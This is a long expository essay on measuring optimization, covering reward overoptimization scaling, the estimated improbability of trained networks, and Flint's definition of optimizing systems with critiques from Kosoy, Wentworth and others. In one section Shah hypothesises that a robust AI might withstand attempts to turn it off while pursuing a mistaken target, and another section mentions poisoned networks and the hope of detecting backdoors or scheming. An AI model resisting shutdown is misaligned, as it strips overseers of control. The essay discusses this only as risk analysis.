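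Two methods build on this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses Best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws the number of answers at random, and finds that it comes very close to exponential tilting. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that chooses among n answers at random but favours those with higher rewards. It proves that the KL divergence between this method and exponential tilting shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

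The proxy score gave a better comparison of the two methods, which looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy score has its own drawback as a measure of optimization, since its units come from a particular reward model.

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested distinguishing power, which is what an observer sees a mind achieve in the world regardless of how it searches, from effort, or "optimization pressure", which depends on the search procedure. In these results, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling measures effort. Gao and colleagues could have used their data to measure power as well, by counting how many of the model's ordinary answers had a gold score at least as high as the selected answer's.

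### How much optimization a reward model can support

Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fit results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curve on these methods. The gold score was the share of comparisons the model won with GPT-4 as judge. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fit about as well. The data therefore support using the square root more clearly than they support any particular curve.

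Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root with a simple model in which the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from a baseline that ignores rewards can't gain more than

σ√(2K)

in expected reward. The reason is that the tail of a bell curve is thin. The chance of an answer at least t standard deviations above average falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so reaching that level takes about t²/2 nats. With a perfect scorer, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations on average, and the theorem allows at most 1.92 for the same divergence.

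The amount of preference data also limits the gain. Comparing M pairs of answers covers at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, a policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM relevant answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), even with an unlimited KL budget. They conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. By this bound, ten times as much data supports at most about 3.3 more bits.

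To test this, they repeated Gao's experiment with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score at any n.

For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the statistical test could not distinguish it from the predicted curve. When the researchers added realistic noise to the comparisons, changing a third of the labels, log M did slightly better for this proxy. With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

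Aouad and colleagues describe KL divergence as a measure of "optimization effort", so they meant to quantify optimization, though not in Yudkowsky's sense. They found nearly the same fits with exponential tilting as with best-of-n sampling. However, they approximated tilting by reweighting the same 8,192 answers and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't answer Gao's objection to comparing methods by KL divergence. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

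### Networks found by guessing

One can also measure the optimization in a trained network by how often randomly drawn weights would do as well. Random weights serve as the baseline because training normally starts from them. Kosoy's measure similarly compares a policy with randomly drawn policies.

For very small problems, random guessing can be tested directly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained image classifiers with methods that do not use gradients. Their "guess and check" method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. The paper's slides show a test on 16 images from two classes of handwritten digits.

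The average number of guesses is the reciprocal of the baseline probability of a perfect training score, so the base-2 logarithm of that number equals Yudkowsky's measure. If random networks labelled each image by an independent coin toss, one in 65,536 would get all 16 right, which is 16 bits. Real networks don't label images independently, so the true number of bits will differ. The method soon becomes impractical as the number of images grows. On the coin-toss assumption, 100 images would take about 10³⁰ guesses, or 100 bits.

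Chiang and colleagues set out to study why networks generalize, meaning that they work on new data, rather than to measure optimization power. Many researchers attribute generalization to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which they believe favours simple solutions. But with very few training examples, networks found by guess and check and other gradient-free methods were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD. All networks that fit every training image have the same optimization power on the training task, regardless of how they were found. The experiments suggest that their accuracy on new images comes largely from the baseline, because most of the random networks that fit the training data also generalize.

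The number of bits matters here because it helps bound a network's error rate on new cases. Suppose a fraction p of random networks fits all n training examples. A network that gets a fraction ε of new cases wrong fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). Among random networks that fit the data, the share with an error rate of at least ε is then at most about e^(−εn)/p. If fitting 10,000 examples takes 100 bits (p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰), a random network that fits them almost certainly has an error rate below 1%.

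In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a result of this kind for deep networks with continuous weights. They consider a network with D layers of W neurons each, with weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data. If a smaller network, with layers of w neurons, can explain the data, there are many ways to embed it in the larger one. Roughly, only the weights leading into its w neurons in each layer have to be right, and the rest hardly matter. So about w × W × D of the roughly W² × D weights have to be right, which is 1% if w is 10 and W is 1,000.

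The resulting error bound is proportional to wWD divided by the number of examples, with a further factor that depends on the depth of the smaller network. It holds even though the random draw does not favour simple networks. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker bound for data with some labels corrupted by an adversary. Their subject is generalization, but their argument relies on the improbability of fitting the data. They acknowledge that this learner could not be run on a large network because it would take far too many draws.

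Counting trained networks has a similar limit. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights and counting how often each pattern of test answers appears. With a million networks, a pattern with a probability far below one in a million (about 20 bits) will probably never appear. The counts also estimate the probability of a pattern after training, so they can't serve as a no-optimizer baseline.

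### The probability of a trained language model

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) introduces a way to estimate much smaller probabilities. Scherlis and Belrose applied it to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated the probability that a network drawn from the model's initialization distribution would behave almost identically to the trained model, meaning that their predictions would differ by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average. The estimate is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter.

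Nobody could sample networks until one matched. Instead, the method starts at the trained weights and measures how far one can move before the behaviour changes too much:

1. Pick a random direction in the space of all weights.
2. Search for the distance at which the divergence reaches 0.01 nats.
3. Repeat for many directions, usually 100 to 1,000 for the larger networks.
4. Combine the distances into an estimate of how much of the initialization distribution lies inside this region.

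In a space with millions of dimensions, a slightly longer distance encloses a much larger volume, so a few rare directions account for nearly all of the total, and a random sample usually misses them. The basic estimate is correct on average over all possible samples, but a typical estimate is too small by a factor with millions of zeros. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often from directions in which the weights matter less, using information that the common training algorithm Adam already collects. This produces much larger estimates. The method very rarely overestimates, so they treat a larger estimate as more accurate, but they don't know how close even the improved estimates are to the true volume.

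The figure also differs from optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense. It measures the improbability of behaving like this particular model, whereas Yudkowsky would count every network that predicts text at least as well, including those that make different mistakes. There could be vastly more of these networks than ones that behave like this model. Both problems make the figure too high, so 1.2 billion bits is better treated as a rough upper limit on the optimization power needed to predict text about as well as Pythia 31M.

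The method also counts only networks connected to the trained one by a straight path of similar behaviour. It therefore misses equivalent networks elsewhere, such as those with a layer's neurons in a different order. This omission is small by comparison, since reordering a layer of 1,000 neurons accounts for only about 8,500 bits.

The estimate also exceeds the model's file size, which is another reason for caution. Storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes about 1 billion bits, so writing down the weights would describe the model in fewer bits than the estimate implies. Either the estimate is still much too high, or the initialization distribution is a poor guide to where trained weights end up, or both.

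The cutoff of 0.01 nats is also a choice. Over most of the range tested, halving it added about half a bit per parameter, or 15 million bits for this model. The total therefore means little on its own, but one can still compare totals for networks with the same architecture and cutoff.

Scherlis and Belrose predicted that the number of bits would rise during training as a network learns more, and it generally did. For Pythia, the probability dropped quickly at first and then fell roughly exponentially. An exponential fall in probability is a steady rise in bits, so this somewhat supports the assumption that training bits grow in proportion to steps, at least after the early drop.

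Scherlis and Belrose also predicted that networks that generalize badly would be more improbable than networks that generalize well. To test this, they trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each and "poisoned" one by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both still did well on the training images. The poisoned network ended up with more bits, as predicted, although it had fewer for much of the training. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the error on ordinary held-out images and the error on the poison images also diverged sharply. The difference in bits was visible even when they tested both networks only on clean training images, on which the two behaved almost identically.

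This is the clearest case of such a number providing information about a trained network that its behaviour on the training data does not. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the number as a measure of the network's complexity rather than of optimization, and hope it will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming. They also speculate that measuring it on a narrow task, such as a set of mathematics problems, might indicate how hard a model is "thinking".

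### Direct uses of Yudkowsky's measure

The forum page for *Measuring Optimization Power* lists dozens of later posts and comments that link to it. As of January 2025, none of the listed titles mentioned a measurement on a game-playing program or a language model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has made one, because a post might include a measurement that its title doesn't mention, and the list doesn't cover academic papers.

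Anyone could easily convert published test results into bits of optimization. Suppose a language model correctly answers 90 out of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing would do at least that well with a probability of about one in 2¹⁴⁰, so the model scores 140 bits against that baseline. With 80 correct answers, it would score 99 bits. But for a given test and baseline, the number of bits contains no more information than the number of correct answers.

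## Optimizing systems as systems that converge despite disturbance

An observer applies Flint's definition by running a whole system, disturbing it, and checking where it ends up. Unlike a score in bits, the definition does not require a baseline.

### The parts of the definition

*The Ground of Optimization* defines an optimizing system using four concepts, illustrated here with a ball rolling in a valley. The configuration space contains every state the system could be in, such as every position of the ball in the landscape. The target set contains the states the system tends toward, such as the ball lying at the bottom. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target set, such as the ball being anywhere inside the valley. A perturbation is a change to the system from outside while it is running, such as a knock that pushes the ball sideways.

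An optimizing system tends to move from any state in the basin to some state in the target set, even if it is perturbed along the way. The target set has to be smaller than the basin, but it can contain many states. For example, a ball rolling in a valley with several low points still counts as an optimizing system if a knock sends it to a different low point.

A billiard table is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The balls always come to rest, but moving one a few inches while they are bouncing around changes where they stop, so there is no small set of arrangements that they keep returning to. Flint also rules out the universe as a whole, even though it is drifting toward maximum disorder. Nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are close to maximum disorder, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. He writes that the universe is at most an extremely weak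 optimizing system.

Flint says that a system "dies" when something pushes it past the edge of its basin, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin. Real systems also run down, so a sealed chamber with a tree in it will eventually contain only gas. To allow for this, he suggests either assuming an outside power source or requiring convergence only up to some time T.

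### One system instead of two

Flint treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as a single system. He was influenced by *Embedded Agency*, in which Demski and Garrabrant describe the problems with treating an agent as separate from its environment. Real agents are made of the same matter as their surroundings. A theory in which an agent affects the world only through its chosen actions has difficulty describing an agent that improves its own reasoning, or what would happen if an agent took an action that the laws of physics determine it will not take.

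Flint insists on describing systems physically. When a computer runs gradient descent, he takes the configuration space to be the possible arrangements of the computer's atoms rather than the possible values of the numbers being searched, because the numbers alone are inert and something outside the description changes them.

Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable the result is, whereas Flint considers where the same system would have gone from other starting points and after other disturbances, so the two can disagree. A lottery win may score 23 bits even though the lottery isn't an optimizing system in Flint's sense, since nudging one of the balls during the draw would probably have changed the winner. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but it scores about zero bits if the baseline is what happens without intervention, because it would have reached the bottom anyway.

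Given a baseline, one outcome is enough to score optimization power, but showing that a system converges takes many runs or a good understanding of how it works.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three further quantities for describing an optimizing system:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not if someone alters the memory that holds its critical code.
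- *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it optimizes.
- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an equally good optimizing system.

He gives no units or formulas for them. Applied to four of his examples, they come out roughly as follows.

| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
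|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Absorbs changes in the ball's position and speed, but not in its shape | Low | Very low |
| Ball and robot | Also absorbs obstacles, but is vulnerable to changes in the robot | High | High |
| Tree | Absorbs the loss of leaves, branches or even the trunk | Low | Intermediate |
| Team building a house | Absorbs missing walls and scattered materials | Fairly high | Fairly high |

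Flint does not rate the plain ball's duality or the building team's duality or retargetability, so those entries are inferences from his definitions.

The robot's goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley, so the target set is the same with or without the robot. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, a ball moved only by gravity gets stuck behind it, but a sufficiently intelligent robot lifts the ball over. One can imagine a series of increasingly capable robots, and Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree.

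The robot also makes the system vulnerable in new ways. A cut wire can disable the robot, and a flipped sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No comparably small change to a valley will make a ball roll somewhere else. Flint suggests that changes like the flipped sign point toward something like the idea of an agent, because people can use them to make a system's target match their own goals.

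In the tree example, Flint imagines a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. The vast majority of possible arrangements of those atoms are only a haze of gas. The target set is all the arrangements with a full-grown tree, and the system reaches one of them from a seed, a sapling or a stump.

It is hard to say which part of the tree does the optimizing. Natural selection produced the tree but is not at work in the cube while the tree grows. The tree's DNA is another candidate, but it does nothing without the machinery of the cells, and damaging it in a few cells makes little difference to the tree. That redundancy also makes the tree hard to retarget. To give it leaves of a different shape, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

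The building team is also in a sealed chamber, with food, beds, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. If someone removes walls at night, the team replaces them the next day. If someone scrambles the atoms thoroughly enough, no team is left to build the house. The division between builders and materials seems clear, and changing a few figures on the blueprint would produce a different house. In these respects the team is more like the robot than the tree.

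### The basin of a square-root program

Flint's opening example is a short Python program that finds the square root of two. It minimizes the objective (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2), by moving its estimate x against the slope in steps of 0.001 times the slope. Each step therefore replaces x with

x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

The program stops when the size of the slope falls below 10⁻⁸. From Flint's starting estimate of 1, this takes about 1,300 steps. If someone pauses the program and overwrites x with another number, the following steps correct the change and the program still finds the answer. Flint points out that this is unusual. Overwriting an important variable in a web server while it handles a request would probably crash it or produce a wrong response.

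According to the essay, the initial estimate can be "any number whatsoever", but this is false of the program as written. Each step multiplies x by 1.008 − 0.004x², and the value of this factor determines what happens:

| Starting estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stops at once at 0 |
| Between 0 and 15.87 | √2 |
| 15.88 to 20.99 | −√2 |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | √2 |
| 22.13 to 22.40 | −√2 or √2, in alternating and ever narrower bands |
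| 22.41 or more | Crashes |

Negative starting estimates give the same results with the signs reversed.

For starting values up to about 15.87 (√252), the factor is positive, so the estimate stays positive and settles at √2. Above that, the factor is negative and the estimate jumps across zero. Starting from 20, for example, it jumps to −11.84 and then settles at −√2. Beyond about 22.41 (√502), each jump is larger than the one before. Starting from 23, the estimate passes 10⁹⁰ in size after seven steps, and the program then crashes because the next calculation produces a number too large to store.

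The size of the basin depends on what counts as the target. The objective is equally low at √2 and −√2, and if both count, the basin runs from about −22.4 to 22.4, with a few gaps such as zero. Flint's target set contains only √2, so the basin is split into separate intervals, and changing the estimate from 15 to 16 during a run produces a wrong answer.

It also depends on how one measures size. Flint's set of starting states has one state for each number the computer can represent. Computers normally store such numbers in 64 bits and can represent far more numbers near zero than elsewhere. Nearly half are within about a billionth of zero, where the slope is so small that the program stops at once. About half are above 22.4 or below −22.4. Only about 1.7% of representable starting estimates lead to √2 or −√2, although almost every point between −22.4 and 22.4 on the number line does.

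Making the step size ten times smaller extends the basin to about 70.7 on each side, but the program then takes about ten times as many steps. The example still holds, because the program recovers from a wide range of changes. But a basin has to be measured, even for a program of a few lines with an obvious purpose.

The essay's claim that a perturbed run ends with exactly the same answer needs a similar correction. Flint makes the claim about a program that has time to converge fully, but this program stops slightly early, so runs that approach √2 from below and from above give answers that differ by about a billionth. When a commenter questioned the last digit, Flint accepted that most numerical algorithms are less stable than he had claimed.

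In another comment, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by how small the target set is relative to the basin, with zero meaning they are the same size. The program accepts answers in two intervals with a combined width of about 2.5 billionths, and the basin is about 44.8 wide. If the baseline is a uniform distribution over the basin, hitting this target counts as about 34 bits of optimization. Making the stopping rule ten times stricter would add 3.3 bits.

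The program is also easy to retarget. Changing the 2 to a 3 in its formula for the slope makes it find the square root of three. Reversing the sign of the step makes it converge to zero from anywhere between −√2 and √2, because it then climbs the objective instead of descending it.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan used his bottle cap as a counterexample to a simple definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. He admitted that the cap was not a compelling objection to Yudkowsky, whose message-length test excludes such a simple object. But he was uncomfortable with that test, because a system can seem to be an optimizer even if it is complicated, imperfect and fully predictable from its source code.

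He therefore added the example of his own liver, which has no simple physical description. Without it he could not stay alive or earn money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine his liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. The simple definition implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, which seems wrong.

In Flint's framework, a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system because its basin of attraction is no larger than its target set. Both consist of the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle. If someone moves a water molecule outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

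*The Ground of Optimization* treats a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles on the way to a high bank balance. The person's liver is a necessary part of this system, but Flint argues that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Flint concludes that the question "is X an optimizer?" will not always have an answer.

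Filan replied that a liver clearly optimizes something, since it reliably performs its tasks and helps keep the body in balance. He had asked whether it optimizes his income, and he thought it did not. Flint's definition can accommodate the first point, because one can treat the liver and the bloodstream as a system and test whether blood sugar returns to normal after a disturbance. Flint does not answer the question about income, but replaces it with a different one.

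Commenters on Filan's post had suggested more direct answers. One proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and connect the sensing to the action so that some objective tends to increase. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer because it senses nothing, and a liver does not optimize its owner's bank balance because it senses the blood but not the balance. Another commenter suggested that a liver is better described as optimizing health, which in turn affects income. A third imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing equipment, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including when people tried to remove it. This is close to the idea of robustness that Flint later made central.

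Filan, however, wanted a definition that would let people tell from an algorithm's source code whether it was an optimizer, so that they could avoid running a dangerous one. Flint's definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't provide a method for inspecting code. A little algebra is enough to predict the square-root program's behaviour from its code, but somebody would probably have to run a large neural network and disturb it to see how it behaves.

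### A verdict on a neural network

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has argued that most useful AI systems are not goal-directed agents, gives face recognition as an example of an intelligent system that is not an agent. Flint places optimizing systems between intelligent systems and goal-directed agents. He counts a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place as a goal-directed agent, and a tree as an optimizing system but not an agent. He classifies a program that identifies faces with a feed-forward network, which passes an image through its layers once, as an AI system but not an optimizing system.

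The essay reaches this verdict without a test and does not spell out its reasoning. Presumably the reasoning is that the network computes its answer in a single pass, whereas gradient descent has later steps that can correct a disturbance. That is plausible, but a test would be more informative. A researcher could alter the values in one layer while the network processes a photograph and see whether it still names the right person. It might well do so after small changes, and the researcher would then have to decide how much recovery is enough and which states belong to the target set. The first systematic attempt to apply the definition in this way used patterns in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, instead of a trained network.

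### Tasks, generality and AI risk

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and author of the Alignment Newsletter, tried to restate the main arguments about AI risk using Flint's definition. In a comment under the essay, he defined a task as an environment plus a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target set. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target set and how robust the system is to perturbations. For example, a robot carpenter in a workshop solves the task of making a chair if the workshop still ends up with a chair when someone hides the tools.

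The generality of an object's intelligence depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it solves them. An optimizing AI is a program that solves at least one interesting task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an optimizing AI at least as general as a human. Shah noticed that the definition of an optimizing AI includes accounting software, since an accountant and a spreadsheet together reliably produce correct accounts. He suggested requiring the system to be robust to changes in what the human does.

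Under this definition, the argument for AI risk becomes an argument about robustness. As optimizing AIs become more general, people will apply them to more economically valuable tasks, and the AIs will withstand more kinds of perturbation, possibly including attempts to turn them off. If the target set is not quite what people wanted, the system could keep moving toward it whatever they do, so greater robustness is not always an improvement. One could test for this kind of robustness by trying to switch a system off in a safe setting and seeing whether it still reaches its target.

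Shah also restated the case for learned optimizers. He argued that deep learning needs so much data that training a separate system for every task would never reach human performance, so if deep learning does lead to AGI, it will do so by producing a system that can take on new tasks itself. A commenter described a possible exception, a giant model trained to predict data, with a separate interface for giving it tasks. The two together might count as AGI, though neither would on its own, and the combination did not resemble a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues defined it. Shah agreed that it did not fit their definition, but he disliked that definition and used the term more loosely, for any model that carries out something like reasoning when it runs.

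He considered it an advantage that the new framework gave no special place to internal search or to maximizing expected utility, which becomes just one possible design for an AGI. But he could not use the framework to express outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right training objective, and took this as a sign that the idea might matter less than he had thought. He was more troubled that he could not express intent alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. The framework describes only what a system does, and "trying" requires some notion of motivation.

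Behaviour alone can also fail to show what a system is capable of. Shah remarked that he could lock puppies in cages but would not, so an observer who only watched his behaviour could not tell that he could. Flint had suggested that a general system needs to receive information about each goal, so one could study a rule that turns any goal into a suitable object, then test that object in its environment. Shah thought this helped because the observer then asks what the system would do if it had the goal.

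Another difficulty was mild optimization, where an AI settles for a good enough result instead of pursuing the best one. A commenter proposed giving such an AI a larger target set containing all the acceptable results. Shah replied that this treats the target set as something built into the AI, whereas in Flint's framework it describes what the whole system does. He thought mild optimization needed a continuous scale of better and worse states, such as a utility function.

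Flint offered a partial substitute for intent alignment. He counted an AI as aligned in its effects if adding it to a person's existing efforts changes how quickly or reliably they get where they are going, but not where they end up. An intent-aligned AI might be one that has such effects in most harmless environments but can fail when something unlikely goes wrong. He conceded that this missed the spirit of the original idea, which was about looking inside an AI to understand its goals.

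## Whether convergence separates optimizers from other systems

Some critics of Flint's definition think it counts too many systems as optimizing systems, others think it counts too few, and at least one thinks mathematicians had already defined the same concept.

### Attractors and the clause on perturbations

In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy points out that its definition closely matches that of an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of how states change over time). An attractor is a set of states that a system tends toward from many starting points and stays close to after a slight disturbance. Flint acknowledges the connection but is unsure whether the theory covers systems that settle in some respects but not in others, as when a ball comes to rest while the grass around it keeps growing. Kosoy replies that such cases are completely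 standard in the theory.

The theory also shows a mistake in the essay. Flint gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which a system repeats the same loop, although he had already said that a satellite is not an optimizing system. The earlier statement is correct, because a satellite pushed into a different orbit does not return to its old one. A pendulum clock does have a limit cycle, because its mechanism gradually restores the swing to its usual size after a push.

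Kosoy also calls the clause about perturbations redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target, a system that is disturbed but stays in the basin will still reach the target.

That is true of a single change to the system's state, but a disturbance can also change the rules it follows. Consider a program that minimizes x² − 6x + 10, which is lowest at x = 3. The slope is 2x − 6, and with a step size of s, each step replaces x with

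x − s(2x − 6)

This multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2s. With s = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth at every step, wherever x starts.

| Change during the run | Result |
|---|---|
| x from 4 to 50 | Still converges to 3 |
| s from 0.1 to 0.9 | Still converges to 3, overshooting at each step |
| s from 0.1 to 1.1 | Swings away from 3 in ever larger jumps |
| The 6 in the slope to an 8 | Converges to 4 |

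If the state is only the value of x, the basin is the whole number line. That predicts the first result but none of the others, so the clause on perturbations adds something. But Flint wants to describe the whole computer, atom by atom. The state then includes s and the 6 as well, so all four changes are changes of state. The first two leave the system in the basin and the last two move it out, as Kosoy's argument implies.

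So the criticism is correct for the definition as Flint intends it. But the basin then has to cover altered versions of the machine as well as different starting estimates, which makes it much harder to find. Mathematicians treat persistence under changed rules as a separate property, called structural stability, and Flint could do the same.

Repeated disturbances can keep the program from ever finding the answer, even when no single disturbance takes x out of the basin. For example, if someone adds 1 to x after every step, with s = 0.1, x settles at 8 instead of 3. The definition therefore needs some limit on how often disturbances occur.

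### Learning and the range of dangerous systems

Kosoy's main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Kosoy finds this idea in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and in Yudkowsky's requirement that intelligence work across domains.

Without a narrower definition of optimization, a theory of the risks from optimizing systems would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection. It would also have to cover runaway global warming and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical accident in which a particle accelerator creates an expanding bubble of more stable space. These risks call for very different precautions from those for AI.

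Flint's framework can represent learning to some extent, because the state can include facts that the system doesn't know. Suppose a robot has to escape from a maze that could have any of 1,000 layouts. A robot that has memorized one route escapes from one layout, while a robot that explores and remembers escapes from all of them. If the state includes the layout, the second robot has a basin about 1,000 times as large.

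However, a ball in a wide valley also has a large basin of attraction, even though it learns nothing. A definition that singles out learning would have to specify which parts of the state are facts about the surroundings that the system must discover. Specifying this would restore the division between agent and environment that Flint wanted to avoid.

Flint does not claim to have defined agency. A commenter asked whether placing a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy a system that optimizes for a big black hole. Flint said it would, and compared it to a ball rolling down a hill.

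Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that is an optimizing system but not an agent, since Flint illustrates this category only with a tree. A Hopfield network, a type of neural network that stores patterns, seems to qualify. Given a damaged copy of a pattern, it updates its units until it settles on a stored one, even if someone flips a few units along the way. But this example is harmless, and Flint thought optimizing systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world. Kosoy thinks the danger comes from agency, which can arise in systems that nobody designed as agents.

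### A solver without a path

Wentworth's biggest objection was that the definition requires time. He described a program that minimizes a function by finding a formula for its slope and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. For x² − 6x + 10, it solves 2x − 6 = 0 and returns 3. It has no running estimate that moves toward the answer. The usual statement of an optimization problem also doesn't mention time.

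Flint replied that purely algebraic solvers are rare in practice, because iterative methods usually cope better with numerical errors. Even the quadratic formula requires a square root, which computers typically find by iteration. He accepted that his definition excludes algebraic solvers, even though people would ordinarily call them optimization algorithms. But he was interested in processes that correct errors, and algebraic solvers don't. If someone overwrites a solver's answer of 3 with a 4 just before it prints the result, it prints 4, whereas gradient descent would move an estimate of 4 back toward 3.

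This answer is consistent, although it doesn't cover everything that people call optimization. In Flint's examples, the iterative part solves only a subproblem, and the rest of the program combines the results without iterating. Wentworth pointed out that if an AI reasons in this way, aligning the parts that converge may not align the whole.

Wentworth also mentioned systems that test many options in parallel and keep the best, as best-of-n sampling does. Whether these count as optimizers under the convergence criterion depends on when the disturbance happens. If someone replaces one of 16 answers with gibberish before the scoring, the scorer will normally pick a good answer from the other 15, but the system can't repair the winning answer if someone garbles it afterwards.

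### The size of the target set

Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin but doesn't say how much smaller. One commenter asked whether one state fewer would be enough. Flint suggests measuring optimization by the relative sizes of the two sets, which would give such a system a score of almost zero, but this requires a way to measure size.

Another commenter described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. As with Armstrong's agent that prints zero, making the variable longer adds bits of optimization without making the task harder. Adding irrelevant variables that always go to zero also enlarges any system's basin. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but observers might still disagree about which is simplest.

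Whether a system counts as optimizing also depends on the target chosen. In comments a colleague posted under the essay, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory noted that drag eventually pulls a satellite down. The satellite is therefore an optimizing system if the target is wreckage on the ground. A satellite with rockets that hold it in orbit is an optimizing system for that orbit, with drag as the perturbation.

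Flint's billiard table example has the same problem. The balls always come to rest, and states with every ball at rest are a tiny fraction of all combinations of position and speed. If "all balls at rest" is an acceptable target, the table is an optimizing system after all.

The researcher also objected that Flint had excluded the bottle cap by choosing a basin equal to its target. This criticism seems mistaken, because choosing a target also determines the basin, which is the set of states that lead to that target. With an ordinary cap, water outside the bottle stays outside. The researcher imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, which would give the bottle a larger basin and make it qualify as an optimizing system.

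Another commenter thought the basin shouldn't have to be larger than the target. A highly capable AI, for example, might want only to keep a chess set in a particular position and lose interest once anyone disturbs it. If the state is just the position of the pieces, the basin and the target are identical, so the system doesn't qualify. Flint could answer by including the rest of the room in the state. The basin would then contain states in which someone is reaching for a piece, and the target would contain only those in which the set is safe.

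### Entropy and the choice of variables

Flint did not count the universe as an optimizing system because states near maximum entropy make up almost all of its basin. The Johns Hopkins researcher concluded the opposite, that a system that moves nearly every state in its basin into the target must be a strong optimizer. Another commenter cited a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution.

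The answer depends on how one counts states. Suppose 100 gas molecules move around a box, and the target is to have between 40 and 60 of them in the left half. If we count every way of assigning the molecules to the two halves, about 96% of the assignments are in the target, so reaching it takes only about 0.05 bits. If we count only how many molecules are on the left, 21 of the 101 possible numbers are in the target, so reaching it takes about 2.3 bits. Flint counts the first way. The commenter with the metal bar preferred the second, because people care about large-scale properties.

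The first way of counting is a problem for Flint's own examples. In a closed system, the laws of physics can't turn a large set of microscopic states into a smaller one, so if the state includes every atom's position and speed, the target can't be smaller than the basin. One commenter illustrated this with a sealed container of soil, air and fungal spores. The total entropy in the container rises as a mushroom grows, even though the mushroom looks like a special outcome.

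Flint can respond by counting only some of the variables, such as the positions of the atoms, or by letting waste heat leave the system. Physicists often make such choices. But someone then has to decide which variables to count, and a choice that lets the mushroom qualify as an optimizing system may also let the metal bar qualify. A pattern in the Game of Life that dies out and leaves an empty board raises the same difficulty.

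### Purpose as feedback

Engineers and philosophers had argued over very similar cases since the 1940s. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, one influential account grew out of Norbert Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft device meant to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and a goal.

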